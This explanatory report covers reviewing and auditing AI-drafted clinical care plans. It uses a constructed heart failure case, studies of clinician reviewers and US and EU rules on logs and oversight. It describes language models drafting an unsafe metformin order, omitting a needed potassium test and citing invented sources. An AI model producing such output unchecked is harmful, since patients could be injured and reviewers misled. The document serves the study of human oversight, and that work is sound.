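# Auditing AI-generated clinical care plans: what human reviewers need, record and can verify

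## What an AI-generated care plan is and what auditing one involves

A care plan is a document that sets out a patient's problems, goals, treatments, monitoring and follow-up, and who is responsible for each. Hospitals write one when a patient goes home, and primary care practices keep them for people with long-term illness. Software writes the first draft of an AI-generated care plan. The software is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to an input. It works from a consultation or from the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of notes, results, medicines and orders. A licensed clinician, the reviewer, then checks the draft, changes it if needed and takes responsibility for it.

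Auditing such a plan covers two activities. In pre-signature review, the reviewer checks the plan before it takes effect. Retrospective audit means later reconstructing how the plan was made and who decided what.

### The parts of a plan and the people who write it

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs US public health insurance for older people, pays clinicians to manage patients with two or more chronic conditions, and the care plan is part of that service. CMS's *Chronic Care Management for Complex Conditions* lists the medical elements a plan may include (problem list, prognosis, measurable treatment goals, planned interventions and symptom management), along with a caregiver assessment, an evaluation of the patient's surroundings, coordination with outside practitioners and a periodic review. CMS adds that, because of diagnostic uncertainty, it does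 not define these plans. A reviewer can therefore check a plan against the list for possible gaps, but can't use it to determine which elements are obligatory.

Clinicians delegated the drafting of care plans long before language models existed. Under the billing rules in CMS's *Chronic Care Management Services* (2019), complex chronic care management includes setting up or substantially revising a comprehensive care plan and requires 60 minutes a month of clinical staff time directed by a physician or other qualified professional. A nurse may write much of the plan while the physician is responsible for it. The physician can ask the nurse why a line is there. A language model will also produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is newly generated text and may not match how the model produced the line.

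### A constructed patient

The patient in this example is invented. She is 74 and is leaving a US hospital after treatment for heart failure. She also has type 2 diabetes, and her average blood sugar is above her target. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter, is 38 millilitres per minute for a standard body size. This is in the range for stage G3b of chronic kidney disease (30 to 44). Her potassium on the day she leaves is 4.6 mmol/L, which is within the normal range.

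She already takes ramipril, bisoprolol, empagliflozin, semaglutide and atorvastatin, and the hospital leaves all five unchanged. Without empagliflozin and semaglutide, the plan would have further gaps. Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that also protects the heart and kidneys, and semaglutide belongs to the GLP-1 class. The American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee (2024), in *11. Chronic Kidney Disease and Risk Management*, recommends both classes for people with diabetes and kidney disease, with SGLT2 inhibitors recommended at an eGFR of 20 or above.

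The draft plan has eight items:

1. Start spironolactone, a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed fluid), 25 mg every other day.
2. Continue furosemide, the diuretic she took in hospital, 40 mg each morning.
3. Start metformin, a diabetes drug, 500 mg twice a day with meals.
4. Weigh herself every morning and phone the clinic about a rapid gain.
5. Keep sodium below 2 g a day.
6. See a cardiologist in two weeks.
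7. Receive a home nurse twice a week for the first month.
8. Walk to her sister's house, 400 metres away, within two months.

The plan contains one unsuitable order, the metformin. It also omits one thing the patient needs, a repeat test of potassium and kidney function after she starts spironolactone.

### Checking the order and the omission

The plan's metformin dose, 500 mg twice a day with meals, is a starting dose on the US label, but her kidney function is a reason to question prescribing the drug. Cardinal Health's *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets* (2025), one company's version of that label, rules metformin out below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient already takes metformin and their eGFR later falls below 45, it says the clinician should weigh the benefit of continuing against the risk. Metformin can cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of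 acid in the blood that has killed patients. The label's boxed warning lists kidney impairment, age of 65 or over and acute heart failure among the risk factors. She has the first two and has just been in hospital with the third.

These thresholds date from 2016, when the FDA, the US drug regulator, changed its metformin guidance to use eGFR instead of blood creatinine alone. The American Diabetes Association committee repeats the rule that clinicians should not start the drug below 45. Other countries use different thresholds. The *Caring for Australians and New Zealanders with kidney Impairment guidelines commentary* treats metformin as standard care, with the dose reduced only below an eGFR of 30 and the drug stopped below 15. By that standard, her kidney function would not rule out the order. "Unsuitable" is therefore a judgement under US rules, and a reviewer or checking program has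 to know which country's rules apply.

The eGFR of 38 also needs checking, because laboratories calculate eGFR from a blood measurement using one of several equations. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* notes that the FDA does not name a preferred one. The choice of equation may not matter for a patient at 38, but it could determine whether the same order is acceptable for a patient at 44.

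Spironolactone itself is a reasonable choice. The European Society of Cardiology's heart failure guideline of August 2026 gives this group of drugs its strongest class of recommendation in chronic heart failure, regardless of how well the heart pumps. The plan orders 25 mg every other day, which Pfizer's *Dosage and Administration*, part of the label for the brand Aldactone, suggests considering when the eGFR is between 30 and 50. Reviewers could have disagreed about 25 mg daily, because Guideline Central (2026), in a summary of the European guideline, gives the starting dose as 12.5 to 25 mg once daily.

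The plan omits the blood test. Spironolactone can raise potassium, and too much potassium can disturb heart rhythm. Pfizer's *Warnings and Precautions* calls for a potassium test within one week of starting, with more frequent tests if the patient has impaired kidneys or takes other drugs that raise potassium. She has impaired kidneys and takes ramipril, which can raise potassium. The same label also calls for periodic monitoring of kidney function. Other authorities differ only on the timing. The American Diabetes Association committee recommends both tests at 7 to 14 days. An older US pocket guideline, ACCF/AHA's *Heart Failure*, recommends them at three days and at one week, then at least monthly for three months. The heart failure schedule from Britain's NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service starts at one week and continues monthly for three months.

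The plan does not order a blood test at the two-week cardiology visit. Even if the cardiologist drew blood then, a test on day 14 would meet the diabetes committee's window but miss the one-week limit on the drug's label. Omitting the test is therefore a fault by all of these standards, while the metformin order is a fault under only some. Yet the omission is harder to notice, because the plan has no line about the test for a reviewer to question.

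### From the record to the signed plan

AI care plan products generally produce a draft in the same stages. Software first selects data from the patient's record, such as recent results, the list of medicines and the discharge notes. It puts these data into a prompt, the input to the model, along with instructions about the form of the plan and sometimes passages from guidelines. The model then generates the draft piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. This process does not check orders against rules unless the developers add such a check.

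The metformin line could have arisen in at least three ways. The software may have left the eGFR out of the prompt or supplied an old value, such as 52 from the spring. Or the prompt may have included the correct value, 38, and the model produced the order anyway because metformin so often appears with "type 2 diabetes". Each case needs a different fix, but all three produce the same line in the plan. A reviewer can tell them apart only by checking provenance, the record of the source data, model, prompt and people behind each statement.

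Next the reviewer reads the draft, usually with only minutes to spend on it among many other tasks. An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change what the software recommended, or to dismiss its warning. If the reviewer deletes the metformin, that override removes an error. If the reviewer instead orders the metformin and dismisses the prescribing system's kidney warning, that is also an override, but it lets the error through. An auditor can therefore learn little about safety from a count of overrides without knowing what each one was. Adding the missing potassium test is a borderline case, because the software had recommended nothing about it. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" for each drafted item could not capture the addition.

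Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is hard to see in a single case because an unedited item doesn't show whether the reviewer checked it. A reviewer who compares all eight items in a plan with the record and finds seven correct will leave those seven unedited, as will a reviewer who signs the plan without checking it.

Once signed, the draft becomes a plan that other people act on. The pharmacy dispenses the metformin, the home nurse works from the list of items, and the patient takes a printed copy home. The plan also becomes source data for the next one. When software drafts that plan three months later, metformin is in her list of current medicines, and the new draft may well read "continue metformin". Under the label, starting metformin at an eGFR of 38 should be avoided, but continuing it is a matter for judgement. An error that a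 reviewer could have caught by checking the label has then become a defensible line without anyone deciding that it should.

### Passing review and failing audit, or the reverse

In pre-signature review, the reviewer checks whether the plan is fit to take effect. The reviewer has the draft and the patient's record, may be able to see the patient, and can still change any part of the plan. In a retrospective audit, the auditor checks whether the plan's history can be reconstructed. The auditor may be a hospital safety team, a regulator or a lawyer, and works from the audit trail, which is the time-stamped record of what the software received and produced and what people did with it. The EHR access log can support that work by automatically listing who opened or changed which part of the health record and when. It can show that someone opened the kidney results, for example, but not whether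 they took them into account.

A clinically sound plan can still fail an audit if the record of how it was produced is missing. Suppose the reviewer strikes out the metformin, adds a potassium test for day six and signs, but the software saves only the final version and discards the draft and the prompt. A year later, nobody can establish that the software proposed metformin to a patient with an eGFR of 38, or that a clinician stopped it. Without that record, the hospital cannot learn from the near miss and the developer cannot correct the fault.

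A bad care plan can pass review and still leave a complete audit record. Suppose the reviewer signs the AI's draft unchanged, and the system stores the data, the prompt, the model version, the draft and the time of signature. On day ten the patient returns with a dangerously high potassium level. The auditors can reconstruct each step and identify who accepted what, but the record did not protect the patient.

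Auditors also know the outcome, which reviewers did not know when they signed. Once the potassium result is in, the missing test seems an obvious omission. A fair audit has to judge the reviewer by the information available at signing, which is another reason to keep the prompt and draft unaltered.

### What would verify each item

The table sorts the eight items by the source most useful for confirming or refuting each one.

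| What would verify it | Items | What the reviewer looks for | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart | Furosemide; cardiology visit | The dose she took in hospital; a booked appointment | Whether the dose keeps fluid off at home; whether she attends |
| A guideline or drug label | Spironolactone; metformin; diet | Kidney and potassium limits; the sodium limit | Whether she tolerates the drugs and can keep to the diet |
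| The patient | Daily weighing; walking goal | Whether she owns scales and can read them; whether the goal is hers | Whether she keeps it up |
| Only later events | Home nursing | Before signature, at most a referral | Whether the nurse comes |

A reviewer needs both the guideline and the chart to settle the metformin question, because the answer depends on her eGFR and on the drug being new to her. The sodium limit is easier to check. *The 2026 Guideline on the Management of CKD in diabetes* (De Boer, 2026), a presentation for the international kidney guideline body KDIGO, gives less than 2 g a day. The American Diabetes Association committee mentions less than 2.3 g, so the plan's figure satisfies both.

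Published guidance supports only part of the walking goal. De Boer recommends 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, or whatever level the patient's heart and body tolerate, and Guideline Central lists personalised exercise among the European recommendations for stable patients. A reviewer cannot use either source to verify that the patient has a sister 400 metres away or wants to walk there. A language model can produce a goal like this that reads just as well but has no basis in anything she said. If a nurse recorded the goal during the stay, the chart would help confirm it; otherwise someone has to ask her.

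With the chart and the guidelines, a reviewer can check the substance of five of the eight items. Two others need a conversation. For the last, home nursing, the reviewer can confirm that it has been arranged but not that the care takes place. The potassium test is missing from the table because the table lists only what the plan contains. To find it, the reviewer has to start from the drug and ask what must happen in the week after the patient starts spironolactone, and who has ordered it.

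## What reviewing clinicians say they need to see

Whether a reviewer notices the missing potassium test depends partly on what the screen shows beside the draft. Researchers have mostly studied this through interviews, design sessions and questionnaires with clinicians. The samples are small, and few participants were judging care plans. Most were judging visit notes, treatment recommendations or messages to patients.

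### The design sessions behind Google's clinician cockpit

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, a Google system that uses a large language model to interview patients by text chat. This version takes the patient's history without giving personal medical advice, then drafts a note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician reviews both before the patient sees anything. The draft covers a single consultation, so it is narrower than a care plan, but its plan section contains the same kinds of item (tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up).

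Before building the reviewer's screen, which they call the clinician cockpit, the team held one-hour video sessions with 10 outpatient physicians who had from 6 to more than 30 years of experience after residency. In the first half, a researcher asked how they use charts and data to make decisions. In the second half, each physician spent 20 minutes silently designing a screen for approving the software's proposals, then explained the design. The researchers suggested thinking of the software as a resident, a doctor in training, who checks in by text before finishing a visit.

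All 10 physicians wanted the draft as a SOAP note, the format in which they had trained. It has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the diagnosis and the reasoning for it) and plan. All 10 also wanted access to the full conversation between patient and software, so that they could see what the patient had confirmed or denied and judge the assessment for themselves. The physicians asked to be able to edit every section before anything went to the patient.

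The finished cockpit follows these requests closely. It shows the transcript on the left, the four sections of the note in the middle and the patient message on the right. The reviewer can edit everything except the transcript and one standard message, then either signs off the drafted message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

A transcript works as evidence here because the software drafts from the conversation. A care plan drafted from the health record has no single equivalent, so applying the physicians' request to care plans means showing reviewers the source material, whatever form it takes. For the heart failure patient, the reviewer would need to see the eGFR of 38 and its date next to the metformin line, and her list of medicines next to the spironolactone line.

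### What seven reviewers said after using the cockpit

Twenty other physicians then used the cockpit in a randomised study with patient actors. They accepted 93.3% of the system's patient messages, some after edits. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed seven of the 20 for 45 minutes each. Before the interview, each of the seven filled in a modified NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. It covered reading the transcript, editing the note and message, and choosing the next step.

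Vedadi and colleagues report these workload ratings in words, without scores. The reviewers found editing mentally demanding, often because they felt they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and whoever handles the billing at the same time. They gave their ratings from memory on an altered scale, so the finding shows that editing was a burden but not how large a burden it was.

The clinicians liked the SOAP format, but in place of the long paragraph that the software wrote under "subjective", they wanted bullet points, with the history of the present illness separate from the list of other symptoms. They also wanted the screen to name the clinical setting, such as an emergency department or a primary care office. They found the two options at the end too few and suggested a direct call to the patient, laboratory tests or imaging, and emergency referral. A reviewer who spots the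 missing potassium test likewise needs a way to order it, because typing "check potassium on day six" into the plan doesn't by itself book the test.

The edits also suggest that reviewers prefer shorter notes. They often shortened the software's notes, for example by deleting its justification for the list of possible diagnoses. Yet the physicians in the design sessions had wanted the transcript partly so they could follow how the software reached its conclusions. Reviewers may want to see the reasoning once and keep it out of the permanent note, but then a later auditor would not have it.

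### Care managers judging plans for their own patients

In a study reported in the conference abstract *Can AI write my care plans?* (Oras, Puis and colleagues, 2026), care managers, who coordinate care for people with long-term illness, chose 11 of their own patients. ChatGPT-5 generated a care plan for each patient from the material care managers use: discharge summaries, national health records, prescription data and the results of interRAI, a standardised assessment of a person's health and daily functioning. The care managers rated each plan on a five-point scale for relevance of the diagnoses, added value, missing information and safety, and wrote comments.

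| What the care managers judged | Result for the 11 plans |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 8 relevant or mostly relevant; 3 with outdated or misplaced entries |
| Safety | 9 safe or minimally risky |
| Added value | 4 with meaningful additions; 5 with little new; 2 with incorrect or confusing details |

The useful additions included a newly documented diagnosis of sleep apnoea, allergy information and more structured follow-up. Most care managers found the plans clear and easy to read. Some thought the plans covered the patient's social and psychological situation better than expected, while others found them too general. The abstract gives no count of missing information, but the comments repeatedly mention active drugs that the plan left out or combined wrongly. In two cases, the care managers saw a potential clinical risk if nobody corrected the error.

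Almost all of the care managers complained that the plans missed recent changes, such as a patient having already stopped a drug. One noted an entry that belonged to the patient's spouse. Someone who has worked with the couple would see that at once, but a hospital physician discharging the patient after four days might not. The care managers knew their patients and had picked them for the study, so they probably reviewed the plans under favourable conditions. They also had no human-written plans to review in the same way for comparison, and 11 cases are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

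### Reasons, sources, gaps and doubts

In the British study *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 general practitioners, three nurses, two pharmacists and two geriatricians about a planned tool for people with several long-term conditions. The tool, which is not a language model, predicts how different drugs would affect a given patient. Participants worked through a prescribing decision for an invented patient, first as they normally would and then with the tool's output. To use the tool, they said, they would need it to save time, fit into existing systems and make the reason for each recommendation clear, and an experienced clinician would have to make the final decision.

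d’Elia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of an AI-based clinical decision support tool for prescribing*, then showed a mock-up of the same tool to 15 prescribers. Thirteen of them had taken part in the earlier interviews, so the two studies largely record one group's views twice. The prescribers asked for drug doses and for the clinical guideline alongside the recommendation. Several thought the most useful part was a short summary of the patient's conditions, measurements and background, because gathering those facts from the health record takes so long. On a care plan, the two requests together would put the metformin label's threshold next to the patient's eGFR.

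Clinicians who already use language models also look for sources. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, American and Dutch physicians described opening the references to check whether they were reliable. Respondents to the survey in *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* consistently rated ChatGPT poorly for citing no sources, although the researchers had not asked it for any. But nurses in the focus groups of *Nurses’ Perspectives on Evidence Dissemination Barriers and Large Language Model–Based Support* had seen convincing answers that cited invented sources.

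References of this kind support medical claims, such as the metformin threshold, but don't establish facts about the patient. *The application of artificial intelligence in the context of person-centred care*, a discussion paper on nursing, argues that a nurse who can't see how a recommendation was produced can't tell whether it is based on the patient's record or on something the software made up. A care plan therefore needs links to both the guideline and the chart entry.

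Neither link shows what information the software never received. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), a design paper on AI-generated care plans, notes that privacy rules may restrict the software to part of the record. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a system that drafts reports on how well people with chronic disease keep to their treatment. It marks missing information as missing in the draft instead of guessing, and places charts of the patient's readings beside the sentences they support.

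Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports and scored them from 1 to 10, where 5 meant equal to the reports they write by hand. They gave 4.75 for identifying missing data and 5.08 for ease of finding information. The second score is barely above the baseline of 5, though Zhang and colleagues call it strong. The physicians also reported no clear time saving, which the researchers attribute to physicians feeling they must check everything because they remain liable. That explanation is plausible but untested, as the study had three reviewers and asked them to rate the time saved instead of measuring it.

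Clinicians also want doubt expressed, though they mean different things by it. The lymphoedema respondents marked ChatGPT down for not mentioning areas of uncertainty or the consequences of leaving the condition untreated. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) cites earlier interviews about software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation, in which clinicians wanted cautious wording by default so that they would have less to correct. General caution helps a reviewer little. If every line of the heart failure plan uses "consider", the reviewer can't tell that the metformin line relies on an eGFR from the spring. With a specific warning, such as "latest kidney result not available", the reviewer knows where to look.

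### A list of information needs

The table below combines these requests with what an auditor would need to reconstruct a decision. The last two columns are an assessment based on the two kinds of audit and do not come from any participant.

| Information | Who asked for it | Pre-signature review | Retrospective audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar, fixed structure | All 10 physicians in the cockpit design sessions | Yes | Of little use |
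| A short summary of the patient | English prescribers | Yes | Of little use |
| Source data or transcript beside the draft | All 10 physicians in the cockpit design sessions | Yes | Yes, as a copy from the time of drafting |
| Guideline and dose for each drug | English prescribers | Yes | Yes, with the edition of the guideline |
| The reason for each recommendation | UK health professionals | Yes, briefly | Yes, in full |
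| Specific doubts | Lymphoedema survey respondents | Yes | Yes |
| Data the software did not have | System designers | Yes | Yes |
| Changes since the last plan | Implied by the care managers' complaints about outdated entries | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and prompt | Not among the reported requests in either cockpit study | Rarely | Yes |

Reviewers did not ask for the model version, which would not help a physician decide whether this patient should start metformin. But an auditor needs it to find out whether other patients received plans from the same faulty version.

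The two uses conflict most over length. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians compared several AI-drafted notes for each case and picked the best and worst. They agreed that a good note is accurate and concise, summarises instead of transcribing, and puts information in the right section. An auditor, however, wants the transcript, the discarded reasoning and the superseded draft. Software can satisfy both by displaying little and storing everything, but the auditor then has to know which parts the reviewer saw. If the system stored a warning about old kidney data on a page the physician never opened, the record could make the physician look better informed than they were.

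Reviewers want to edit every section, but this also conflicts with audit if the system saves only the final version. Links to the chart can cause a conflict too, because a reviewer wants the newest eGFR, while an auditor needs the value that was on the screen when the reviewer signed, even if the laboratory has since corrected it.

Some clinicians already do a form of retrospective checking. Nurses interviewed for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* described going back over patients' conversations with the software, correcting answers that didn't fit the clinical situation and adding what was missing. They saw this as extra work. Other clinicians may leave auditors no record that AI was used. Most of the Ontario pharmacists in *Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice* were unsure whether they legally had to disclose their use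 of AI.

### Asking for information and using it

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) later tested AMIE in a Boston primary care practice. Patients chatted with the software up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit. All 10 physicians in the earlier cockpit sessions had wanted such a transcript, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported not having had a chance to review the transcript or the summary. The other 38 of the 98 visits had no survey, so nobody knows whether the clinician read either document.

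The interviews from the same study were more favourable. The ten clinicians who had seen the most participating patients said the software had shifted their visits from gathering data to verifying it. Both findings can be true, since clinicians may verify carefully when they have time and skip the document when they don't. Interviews alone would not have shown that clinicians sometimes skip it.

Clinicians also describe their own checking loosely. The American and Dutch physicians mentioned looking up references, rereading, asking the model further questions and relying on gut feeling. Gut feeling may catch an absurd dose, but it may miss a problem with a starting dose of metformin for a woman with diabetes, because that prescription looks ordinary. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that physicians' satisfaction with answers did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality,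 and concluded that physicians should not serve as the gatekeepers who validate such information.

Of the 20 professionals whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed, 18 had little or no experience of AI in health care, so many were imagining a tool they had never used. Experience may change what people ask for, as it did with the cockpit, where physicians who had worked through cases complained about long paragraphs and too few options. Even these physicians might not check every suggestion in a busy clinic. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians in Kenyan primary care left their documentation unchanged in 62% of encounters after the software gave advice, though they may still have considered it.

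Interviews reveal least about what reviewers need to catch omissions, because people ask to see the evidence for what a draft contains. The reviewer of the heart failure patient's plan could have the spironolactone label open to the dosing section and still not notice that the plan omits the potassium test, which appears under the label's warnings.

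## What laws and court cases ask of the reviewer and the record

Clinicians want the evidence behind a draft so that they can judge it. US device law gives developers a reason to supply that evidence, because software that lets a professional check the basis of its recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device. Separate rules cover the logs that hospitals and developers keep, and a few states now allow the use of AI only with a clinician's review. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the review was good enough.

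### The test for exempting software from device regulation

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, 2026, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of signals such as a heart tracing.
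2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

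Software that drafts the heart failure patient's plan could meet the first two criteria. The FDA counts a single lab result in the health record, such as a potassium level, as medical information. But if she wore a continuous glucose monitor and the software analysed its readings, the FDA would treat them as a pattern and the software as a device.

The third criterion is harder for a care plan to meet. The FDA interprets it as covering software that offers information and options, but not software that gives a specific treatment directive. "Start metformin 500 mg twice a day" looks like a directive. However, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements (a policy known as enforcement discretion) when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

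One of the FDA's examples of such discretion closely resembles an AI-generated care plan. The software recommends a treatment plan, which may include drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences. The plan should be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a health care professional. If the software also analysed brain scans, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

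Developers can't treat this example as permission for all care plans. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still defines such software as a device but chooses not to enforce the rules. It also exercises this discretion only when a single option is clinically appropriate, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about the heart failure patient's starting dose of spironolactone. The law firm Covington, commenting on a version of the guidance issued three weeks earlier, pointed out that the FDA had not explained how developers should decide when a single recommendation is appropriate.

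Other examples in the guidance suggest that the form of the draft matters. The FDA does not regulate software as a device if it lists treatment options for heart failure, based on disease stage and guidelines, and also meets the fourth criterion. The same goes for software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a professional prepare discharge papers after an operation. A tool that offered the reviewer several diuretic regimens would fit these examples better than one that wrote a finished order. The reviewer would then have to choose, and the record would show the choice.

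### What the software has to disclose

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended use, the intended professional user and the patient population in the software or its labelling. They should also list the input data the software needs and explain how to obtain them. They should describe in plain language the general method, the data it is based on and the results of clinical validation, so that a professional can judge whether the tool suits their patients. Developers may take another approach if it still enables independent review.

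The agency also wants the output to point out missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data, and wants the professional to be able to see how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, for example by matching her results to the criteria in a guideline. The guideline should carry its date or version. Clinicians asked for much of the same information in interviews.

The FDA also warns against information overload, and advises developers to put the facts most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. Physicians using Google's clinician cockpit wanted something similar when they cut the software's long justifications from the notes.

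Language models do not fit this scheme well. A developer can describe how it trained and tested a model, but a reviewer cannot learn from that description why the model wrote a particular line, and cannot rely on the model's own explanation. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several possible methods. Covington criticised the earlier version for leaving it unclear how products based on generative AI could meet the criteria, and this remains unclear in the later version.

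According to the FDA, software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency also points to automation bias, which it says includes errors of omission, where people fail to act because nothing prompted them. The heart failure patient's missing potassium test could become such an error.

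Yet a discharge plan would probably not count as time-critical, even when a physician has only a few minutes to sign it. The FDA's test depends on the task the developer intends the software for. In one example, about treatment options for kidney failure, the agency expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines involved. Software doesn't become a regulated device because a hospital gives its reviewers two minutes per plan. It can therefore be exempt even when reviewers lack the time for the review it makes possible. The test doesn't require the developer to record whether the review took place.

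### HIPAA and the access log

The closest thing to a general US logging rule is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have audit controls, which record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic patient data. This includes a tool that receives a patient's record to draft a plan. These organisations must also regularly review records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports.

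The rule leaves the details to the organisation. It does not list fields that every log must contain, or require organisations to store the prompt, the draft or the reviewer's reasons for a change. It does require them to keep certain compliance documentation for six years, but whether that period covers the raw access logs is debatable. A hospital could therefore comply with the audit-control rule and still be unable to show that its software had proposed metformin.

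Crowell & Moring's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Changes To Speed Patient Access, Support Coordinated Care* (2026) reports that a final rule of November 19, 2026, cuts the deadline for answering a patient's request for her records from 30 days to 15, with general compliance due in July 2027. Patients will then get the signed plan sooner. The right of access covers records that providers use to make decisions about the patient, which generally excludes access logs, so her lawyer would normally have to seek those in litigation.

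### The rollback of the certification rules

A second set of federal rules governs the certification of health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria. Developers can choose whether to certify their software, but hospitals and clinicians need certified software to avoid reductions in some Medicare payments. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system in 2024.

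ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, required developers to support "source attributes", which are standard facts about how a decision-support tool works. There were 31 for predictive AI (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). They included the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). Users had to be able to reach this information in plain language on the screen or through a link. In a letter on the plan to drop these "model cards", the California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

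Source attributes are the same for every patient, just as a nutrition label is the same on every packet, so they are of limited use in checking a care plan. They could have warned a reviewer that a tool's developer had never tested it in people with kidney disease, but they could not have shown whether the software had used this patient's current eGFR of 38 or the older value of 52.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5. The rule appeared on October 28, 2026, and most of its changes to decision support take effect on December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that the rule removes the duties to support source attributes and to let users access and modify them, as well as the requirements for managing the risks of predictive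 tools. When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports. In the final rule, ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for pre-signature review, because a physician with eight items to check is unlikely to open a description of the training data. But low use by clinicians is weak evidence of how useful the same facts are to a hospital choosing software, or to an auditor checking whether the developer had warned against a particular use.

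ONC also removed the certification criterion for care plans, which had required certified software to handle care plan information in a standard format. According to National Law Review, ONC explained that developers need not take the function out of their products, since it is already widespread. Developers also no longer have to test a product's usability with users and report the results, and instead attest that they followed a safety-focused design process.

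Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC’s Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy* listed audit reports among the criteria that ONC first proposed to remove in its rollback, but the final rule keeps all the privacy and security criteria. Certified systems must therefore still be able to record who did what in a patient's file and produce a report of it.

ONC still requires certified software to let users give feedback on evidence-based interventions, the category for rules that come from guidelines or similar evidence. Under HTI-1, the exportable feedback included the intervention, the action the user took, any comment, and the user, date and location, which are the basic contents of an override record. The requirement doesn't extend to predictive interventions, and a language model fits ONC's definition of one because it derives its output from patterns in training data. A dismissed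 kidney alert could therefore fall within the requirement, but a deleted AI-drafted metformin order does not.

Developers may still have reasons to disclose what ONC no longer requires. A company that relies on the FDA's exemption has to enable independent review, and the FDA still recommends describing the data and the validation. For everything else, Legal 500 advises providers to review their software contracts, since many of the capabilities no longer required will depend on contracts and market expectations. A hospital that wants the prompt, draft and model version preserved should write that into the contract. It can't count on an outside audit instead, because the United States has no legislation formally requiring independent audits of clinical AI, according to *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026).

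### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union has stricter written requirements for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Software that recommends treatment for individual patients will often be in that class, because European law generally treats it as a medical device that an outside body must assess. A program that only reformats a clinician's own plan may not be.

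Four articles matter most to a reviewer or auditor:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (usually the developer) | A system that can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |
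| 26 | Deployer (such as a hospital) | Competent, trained overseers with the authority to act; monitoring; keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved their start date to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most care plan software that counts as high-risk would fall under the later date.

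Article 14 comes closest to requiring real review, since it mentions automation bias and calls for the overseer to be able to reject the output. Article 26 requires the hospital to give the overseer the necessary support. Regulators and courts have not yet decided whether a few minutes per plan would satisfy that requirement. Neither article sets a minimum time or requires an overseer to approve every output.

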